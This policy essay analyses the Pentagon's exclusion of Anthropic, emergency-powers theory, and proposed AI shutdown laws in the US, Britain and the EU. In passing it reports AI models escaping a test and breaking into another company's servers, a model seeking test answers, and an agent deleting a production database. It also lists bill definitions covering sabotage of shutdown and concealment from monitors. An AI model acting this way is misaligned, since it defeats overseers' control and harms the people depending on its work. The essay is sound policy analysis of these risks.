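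Officials also gave Anthropic no chance to answer the case against it before they acted, and showed no urgency that would excuse this, so they violated its right to due process. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was still negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a possible deal: "I think we are very close here."

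Lin's order granted Anthropic only part of what it sought. She rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its own AI vendor.

Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. The concern has some merit. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits, which no commander would want to do during an operation. But this is a reason to buy from another vendor, and it does little to show that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

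### The appeals ruling and the request for a rehearing

Hegseth's second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge exclusions under this Act directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to an essay in Lawfare, a site about national security law. The Act defines supply chain risk more broadly than the older statute, referring to "any person" rather than an adversary. It normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth used an emergency provision that lets an agency head act first if national security is urgently at stake.

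In April, the appeals judges declined to pause the exclusion. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case. On September 25, they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that continuing to build Claude into its systems created a risk covered by the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In their view, the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded any limit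 in the Act or the Constitution.

When questioning lawyers at the hearing in May, Katsas was concerned that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model, including any the Pentagon might buy instead, so the case against Anthropic in particular has to rest on the government's distrust of the company.

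Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented because she thought the Act's definition of a supply chain risk did not cover Anthropic. Frazier (2026) made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, writing that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

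The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 Act. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in the statute. But the courts do disagree about whether officials may treat distrust of an outspoken supplier as a security risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.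 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this one too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### How to tell a justified removal from a punishment

One test for the use of emergency powers is whether officials can state their evidence before they act, and whether it holds up when examined by someone who understands the technology. Michael wrote his memo on March 2, the first working day after Hegseth announced the decision. By March 24 he had dropped the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Government lawyers later relied on the possibility that the company would poison a future version of Claude, but they did not show why the Pentagon's testing would miss it.

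It also matters whether officials treat similar companies alike. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other companies because it had refused a contract term and said so publicly. The refusal was a fair reason to stop buying from it, but the public criticism that officials kept citing was not.

The measures were also far broader than the danger they were supposed to address. The March decision pointed out that the president's order would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's post would have barred defence contractors from running their customer service chatbots on Claude. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the Pentagon could have wound down its use of the model through ordinary procurement.

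Courts reviewed the measures against Anthropic. Lin blocked those before her 17 days after the company sued, but the exclusion under the 2018 Act stayed in force for more than six months before the appeals court ruled on it. Other suppliers may find it harder to get a court review, because when the government limits disclosure of a designation under section 3252, the statute bars review of actions taken "under such authority". An essay in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar, but a smaller company facing a secret finding might not have the money to test them.

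By this standard, ending Anthropic's contract would have been justified, and so would barring Claude from weapons systems until the two sides agreed on terms. The government-wide ban and the boycott look like punishment. Officials' behaviour supports this reading. Days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude, and by April other parts of the government were reportedly using Mythos. The formal exclusion under the 2018 Act is harder to judge because it may turn out to be lawful, even though there is very little public evidence that Anthropic was dangerous.

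### What governments do with emergency powers

One case cannot show how often governments misuse such powers. To look for a pattern across countries, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt used the texts of national constitutions in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) to build an index of how easily an executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. About nine in ten constitutions have explicit emergency provisions.

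In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt used statistical comparisons to test whether these provisions help countries cope with natural disasters. Disasters are a useful test because researchers can measure an earthquake's severity separately from the government's response to it. If emergency powers worked as intended, countries that gave their executives more of them should have lost fewer lives in disasters of similar severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in those countries, and that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

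These are correlations, and countries with weak institutions may be more likely to write strong emergency powers into their constitutions. Excluding a supplier is also a much smaller act than declaring a state of emergency. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an executive with more power will use it to deal with the danger.

One obvious safeguard is a sunset clause, which the United States has had for half a century. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. But the president can renew it alone, and usually does. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was one of dozens still in force more than 45 years later.

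Congress was supposed to be a second check. The Act originally let both houses end an emergency without the president's consent, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that such vetoes by Congress were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency the president wants to keep. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

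Courts have sometimes been more effective. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The president had relied on that law to tax imports from most of the world. The justices had to decide only what Congress had allowed him to do in an emergency, not whether there really was one. Lin took a similar approach when she asked what kind of conduct section 3252 covers. Judges can answer such questions without second-guessing military intelligence, but they tend to do so late. By the time of the tariff ruling, the first of the tariffs had been in force for about a year and importers had paid more than $100 billion.

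### Should an emergency order get harder to renew?

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter sunset clause in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". It would let a government respond quickly, but not keep emergency powers for long without support from its opponents. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

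Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue against this kind of check in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). In an emergency, they say, the executive has better information than judges or legislators and can act faster and in secret. It will make mistakes, but courts and legislatures are no better at telling false alarms from real ones, and their attempts to correct the executive may do more harm than its mistakes. Judges usually defer during emergencies, which Posner and Vermeule think is right. On this view, requiring rising majorities would mostly let a minority of legislators, who know less than the officials, end measures that are still needed.

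The designation gives both sides some support. In April, the appeals court refused to supervise wartime procurement, which is the deference that Posner and Vermeule recommend. Congress also did little to help Anthropic through the section 3252 procedure. The committees received letters without the required explanation and apparently did not ask for more. Ackerman's scheme depends on more active legislators, although having to vote would at least stop them from ignoring the matter.

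But the usual reasons for deference hardly applied. The government filed its whole record of the section 3252 decision in open court, so that record held no evidence hidden from judges. Officials had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and gave themselves six more to remove Claude, which makes it hard to believe they had no time to hear from the company. The executive did not have better information either, since its main fear rested on a mistake about how Claude ran on the government's own computers, which Anthropic's engineers could have corrected in an afternoon.

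Under Ackerman's timetable, Hegseth could still have excluded Anthropic on March 3. To keep the order in force, he would have needed a majority in Congress by about mid-March, 60% by mid-May, and 80% by the time of the September ruling. In a closely divided Congress, the order would probably have lapsed in mid-May unless some Democrats had backed it. The actual designation had no end date, so it was up to Anthropic to get it lifted.

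Congress could not hold repeated votes on every supplier that the Pentagon excludes, so a scheme like this would make sense only for orders as sweeping as the president's ban. It would also work badly if an AI system really were dangerous, because Ackerman was thinking of emergencies that fade, as the fear of a second attack does when months pass without one. A model that can help people make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after eight months, yet by then a fifth of the legislature plus one vote could put it back into use. An emergency order could keep such a model offline for the first few months, but a longer ban would need an ordinary law that a simple majority can pass and that does not expire.

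## Proposed shutdown laws in the United States and Britain

The Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 because Congress had never given anyone a general power to withdraw an AI model. Less than six weeks later, two members of the House introduced a bill to create that power. Other lawmakers, the governor of California and Anthropic also produced plans, but none had become law by early December 2026. The plans differ most on what officials must show before stopping a model and whether an order stays in force if nobody reviews it.

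### Which companies and systems the House bill covers

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) comes from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the sponsors were working on the bill before the disclosure.

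The US House of Representatives bill sets one test for the AI system and another for the company. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million to rent at current US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Bhargava, a lawyer whom TechTarget interviewed, expected very few companies to reach the revenue threshold and thought this should reassure businesses that merely use AI.

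If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in June would have no revenue from the previous calendar year, and the law would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. Fable 5 was three days old when Lutnick's letter arrived. Officials could avoid the problem by treating a company's whole line of models as one system, but the text does not make clear whether they may. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, would have to update both definitions every year and could fix the problem then.

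Developers that only publish weights for others to download also fall outside the bill, as Lieu conceded on CNBC in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called open-weight models "a difficult problem" but did not rule out adding them to the bill's alert system later.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

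- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

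Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is the broadest. The bill's examples of it include a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", changes its own safety restrictions, or gains access to its own weights without permission. A Secretary who could not show $100 million in damage might be able to call the same event a loss of control, so the thresholds for deaths and damage might do very little to limit the Secretary's power.

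It is less clear what happens when a system pursues the right goal by forbidden means. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, wrote that OpenAI's model "was just trying to finish its homework" when it went looking for the answers to a test it had to pass. On that description, the goal was OpenAI's own and only the method was unauthorised. He also mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. Many failures of AI agents will probably look like these, and a definition based on the system's goal fits them badly. Officials would have to rely on the example about disobeying instructions.

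The bill does not count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover it. A Secretary could answer that the test ended when the models reached another company's servers. That seems the better reading, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A company fighting an order would argue the opposite.

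### From the finding to the court

The Secretary would act through CISA's director and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The president appoints and can dismiss all of these officials, so the consultation would add expertise but little independence. The bill does not specify how certain the Secretary must be that an incident occurred or require anyone outside the government to confirm it.

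An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could tell the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the text is less strict. It would not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first or explain why one would fail. Even section 3252, the procurement law that Hegseth used against Anthropic, requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

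The bill would give CISA 90 days to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. CISA would have to consider also requiring graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. These might include slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. But the words "credible risk" do not appear in the emergency power. CISA could therefore make a company build the means to restrict a risky model, while the Secretary would have no clear authority to make the company use them until an incident had occurred.

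After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its behaviour, and warn operators and users as far as practicable. A company that received an order at noon on a Monday would have until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary, and by the following Monday the petition would have been either answered or refused by default. Filing a petition would not pause the order.

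A court challenge would go to the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling and does not pause the order during the case. The same court took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and a frontier model kept offline that long may lose most of its customers to newer models. The Secretary would also have to report every order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to publish any findings.

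A company that broke the Act's ordinary rules would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. CISA would first have to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. The bill does not apply to small firms, which the larger fine would ruin. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would take in about $137 million a day, so the fine would cost it less than 15% of that revenue. The threat of a lawsuit is probably more serious. The Secretary could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal judge to order the company to comply.

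### A harmless jailbreak and a $150 million mistake

Suppose that researchers find a way past a covered model's safeguards and get it to write code for a cyberattack, but nobody uses the code, and no one dies or loses money. The model has not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and the researchers chose the goal. On the most natural reading of the bill, this is not a covered incident, so the Secretary could not order anything. The company would not even have to report the jailbreak, because the bill's 15-day reporting duty applies only to covered incidents.

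This is roughly what happened with Fable 5, yet the sponsors present their bill as an answer to that case too. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would address deployed models that have "insufficient guardrails". To apply the bill to a jailbroken model, a Secretary would have to argue that the model is disobeying its developer in a high-stakes context and is therefore out of control. If the courts accepted this argument, nearly any serious jailbreak would allow a shutdown. Since every model on the market may be open to some jailbreak, the Secretary could then act against almost any company they chose. If the courts rejected the argument, the government would again have no suitable law, as on June 12.

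Suppose a company's AI agent handles payments for several retail chains. It misunderstands an instruction, sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts, and causes $150 million in losses. The Secretary could act because neither the developer nor the retailers intended this and the damage exceeds $100 million. The order would still have to be proportionate. If the fault affected only the payment tool, disabling that tool should be enough. If the company had already repaired it, there would be little reason to order anything. If the losses had been $90 million, the Secretary would have had to argue that the agent was out of control. An order would do the most good on the first day, when nobody is likely to know the total losses.

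The company would have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, which is slow for an emergency. Moran's separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an op-ed on Lieu's website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Officials would learn of a dangerous jailbreak under that bill, but they would need a different law to act on it.

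The House bill therefore gives officials more power to act after harm has occurred than before, when an order could still prevent it. Lieu compares his proposal with the recall of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. But the Food and Drug Administration can order a food recall before anyone falls ill, if there is a reasonable probability of serious illness or death. A similar standard for AI would cover a jailbreak that experts judged likely to cause a disaster. It would also rely more on predictions, which officials may get wrong or abuse.

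### Rasser's 72-hour review

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, published *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) on the day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Rasser argued that the government lacked both a trusted body to evaluate security claims and a suitable legal power to act on the results. Congress would have to create both, because without new powers officials would still resort to export law, and new powers would lead to orders based on unchecked claims if there were no agency to evaluate them.

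The proposed agency would grow out of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, it could open a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. Independent evaluators would have to validate the threat, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

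Rasser's default rule is the opposite of the one in the House bill, where the Secretary can keep an order in force by ignoring the company's petition. His rule gives officials a reason to finish their work and protects companies from forgotten orders. It could also put a dangerous model back into use because an understaffed agency ran out of time. That risk seems acceptable if the agency has enough staff and can issue a new order on new evidence, but CAISI is a long way from this. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and he cites an estimate that it would need $84 million a year to be properly equipped.

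The plan also matches remedies to dangers more precisely than the House bill does. The agency could require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. If a model gave moderate help with misuse, the agency could narrow access and require better records. The agency would temporarily restrict a model with a high-risk capability and bypassable safeguards, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

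A 72-hour review that began when Jassy spoke to Bessent would have ended on Sunday, June 14. If the reviewers had agreed with Anthropic that weaker models could do the same things, they would probably have asked for a patch and left Fable 5 online. If they had judged the threat acute, the models could have stayed offline for 30 days, longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted. In that case, the plan's main advantage would have been the written finding, which Anthropic never got.

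Developers probe their own models for months, but Rasser argues that three days would be enough for the agency because it would be checking one specific claim against results from its pre-release review. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five major developers. The argument is convincing for a jailbreak, because testers can run the same prompts on several models and compare the answers. It is less convincing for a suspicion like the one that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, because that depends on intelligence that no test of the model would reveal.

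Rasser also expects the objection that industry would capture the agency or a president would politicise it. He replies that the existing arrangement is worse, since it depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it through Congress rather than industry fees. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings and would itself be subject to a sunset clause. He accepts that CAISI is too exposed to politics today, because the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will.

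### Anthropic's draft and the other federal bills

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would therefore make the decision that the House bill gives to the Secretary. This would have been a strong protection against an order like the one in June, for which officials put none of their evidence in writing.

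The draft would raise the risk that a needed shutdown does not happen. The harmless jailbreak would almost certainly not meet its test. The $150 million mistake might not either, because a past loss does not prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day, so going to court first need not be slow, but the government would need to have persuasive evidence ready. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

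Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The trigger would be the kind of system a company has built, so no incident or emergency would have to occur. The ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason, argues that this would include existing systems. If that is right, the law would order a mass withdrawal of AI that people already use, without anyone assessing each model's danger. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a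 priority for the next Congress.

Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has introduced another kill-switch bill in the House, and the Senate has one, S. 5417. Feldgoise and colleagues group both with Lieu's bill as proposals to require kill switches, and note that only some proposals of this kind would also let officials order their use. The difference matters because a law that only required the switch would let the company decide when to use it, and the company may have strong commercial reasons to wait.

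None of these bills had reached a vote by the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce his own, and that senators expected none of the AI bills before them to advance. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

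Lieu still wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before the new members take their seats in January. As of late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would probably have a better chance then, because Democrats will control the House and on November 18 elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership.

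### State plans in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that set up a panel of experts. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the panel would consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but the order does not require companies to build one. Newsom released a wide range of policy recommendations on November 18, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) described the switch as a way to stop dangerous models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The legislature would still have to pass a law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to pursue the idea.

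A California law could have effects well beyond the state because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a state order would reach the people who can switch their models off. The hardest choice for legislators is whether to allow a shutdown before a court reviews the evidence. Acting that early would help against a fast-moving cyberattack, but it would give state officials much the same power that Lutnick used in June. A reasonable compromise would be to let officials act first and require a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

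New York is at an earlier stage. Governor Kathy Hochul said on September 21 that the state could consider AI kill switches next (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*). The TERMINATOR Act is a separate bill that would extend New York's existing AI safeguards, which take effect in January 2027.

Congress could limit what states do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the oversight of frontier models, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list doesn't include shutdown powers, so California might keep its own but lose the audits that officials would use to decide when a shutdown is needed. In November Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published an outline of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text has followed.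 Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

### Britain's rejected switch

With the backing of 11 MPs, Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would add an emergency power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRound, citing Computer Weekly, reports that the Secretary of State could order data centres or AI systems to shut down if AI posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, national security or essential services. The minister would not have to wait for an incident. The power would also cover cyberattacks and hostile activity by other states.

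Data centre operators would have to install systems that let them comply with a shutdown order, and take part in emergency exercises. The minister would warn them before a shutdown wherever possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Before restarting, a data centre would need monitoring and measures to reduce the risk. This last rule is useful because it sets conditions for a return, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not.

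The amendment differs from the American bill in who would carry out the order. An order to a data centre can stop a model even if its developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate, as long as the model runs in Britain. But a data centre usually serves many customers, and switching it all off would also cut off those unconnected to the danger. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions cause more collateral damage. British officials would therefore need to know exactly which machines to disconnect, which would be harder if the developer, who is best placed to tell them, refused to help.

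Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, supported the amendment, arguing that a country is not sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 14 that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The title quotes from the main argument, which was that a British switch would not stop superintelligence "created in the US".

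That argument is right about a model that runs only on American servers, since a British minister could at most block access to it from Britain. But Britain also has large data centres, and an attacker could run a stolen or open-weight model in one of them. A domestic switch would help in that case, whatever American companies were doing. Britain has good reason to seek agreements with other countries too, but the objection is a weak argument against having a domestic power.

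The table below compares the proposals. A dash marks a term that press reports leave out.

| Proposal | Holder | Trigger | Standard of proof | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | None specified | Petition to the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | None |
| Rasser's agency | A new security review agency | A credible, acute threat | Independent validation, with the burden on the government | Written determination within 30 days, then the courts | Order lapses if the agency misses a deadline |
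| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government must persuade the court | Before any order | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a new department | The system is superintelligent or has precursor traits | — | — | None; the ban is permanent |
| Sobel's amendment | Secretary of State | Catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or life | — | High Court | Restart only with monitoring and mitigation |

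### Objections and the sponsors' replies

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, is the most direct criticism of these plans. Klaassen and Frazier consider it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies who would order it, but only partly specifies what would be shut off, because "shut down such technology" could mean one version of a model or every product built on it. The criticism is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, given how much the Secretary could fit under "loss of control".

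Lieu replies that the alternative is worse. In June, he wrote, Washington had to improvise with a trade law that had no thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". This is a good argument for having a law, but it does not justify the bill's loose definition. CISA may not tighten that definition. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would write rules on which incidents count, but the draft on Lieu's website would have CISA update only the definitions of the companies and systems.

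The events of 2026 make concerns about political misuse harder to answer. The same administration that called Anthropic a security risk for its views on a contract would decide whether an Anthropic model was out of control. The sponsors point to the bill's "clear authority and process", and a company would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. The government would have to make a defined finding and act proportionately, and the company would have a route to a named court. But the first appeal would go to the department that issued the order, and the order would have no end date. The bill also leaves the export-control powers as they are, so a future Commerce Secretary could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter under those powers.

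Supporters often cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. That figure measures support for companies having this ability, and people may feel differently about a member of the Cabinet deciding when to use it.

Businesses worry most about losing a service they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for companies that build on a single model, and an essay in CyberScoop argued that the bill would deliberately build a point of failure into banking, power grids and water systems. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) went further, arguing that the switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent.

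This objection is partly mistaken, because companies that host their own models can already cut everyone off, as Anthropic did within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The bill would mostly require these companies to have a capability they already have. The new risk is that an official could use the switch to shut models down without good reason, or an attacker could gain control of it.

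Lieu answers that the response would be graduated, and that brakes "are what let cars go fast". The bill directs CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to make companies plan for a move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Both provisions apply to the rules that CISA would write in advance, and neither binds the Secretary in an emergency. Unless CISA required those plans, a bank that relied on a covered model could get no warning before an outage.

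## Regulators with existing powers: the EU AI Act and California's driverless-car permits

Some regulators already have the power that American and British lawmakers were still proposing in 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model removed from the European market, and national authorities can remove other AI systems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need to use public roads. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco.

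The EU AI Act lets a company sell a general-purpose model without prior approval, and the Commission can stop it only if it finds a reason to. California requires the maker of a driverless car to get a permit before the car can drive on the state's roads.

### What companies and national authorities must do

Article 20 of the AI Act places the first responsibility on the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The article covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the businesses that use it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. These duties apply without an official order,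 but they rely on the company to judge its own product, and it has a financial reason to avoid a recall.

National authorities can act if the company does not. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says that every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority. According to the summary in the Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority must tell the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

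A national ban can then spread to the rest of the EU. Other countries' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, according to Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024). If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take similar action, so the default favours stopping the system. An objection sends the case to the Commission, which has six months to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited system.

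The procedure is still slower than the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, when the model went offline about a day after Amazon's warning reached the US Treasury. Except in urgent cases, a company first has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure. With the 15 working days for a correction and the 30 days for objections, a prohibited system could stay on sale in some EU countries for about nine weeks after the company first received notice. For other breaches, the period would be about four months. The company is entitled to written reasons and can challenge the measure in a national court.

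An authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the EU AI Act but still endangers people, as the European Commission's *Article 82* sets out. The trigger is the danger itself, so officials do not have to find a breach.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed much of this. The EU published it on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 if the AI is part of another regulated product. Article 20 is one of these rules, so it does not yet bind anyone.

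Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But an authority can enforce only the rules that have taken effect, which for now are mainly the prohibitions and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Since December 2, the prohibitions have also covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

Some countries may not be ready to enforce even those. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office, instead of national authorities, now supervises many systems that companies build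 on their own general-purpose models.

### The Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Only the Commission can use Article 93, but others can prompt it to act. Anyone can complain to the AI Office, employees can report their company confidentially, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert.

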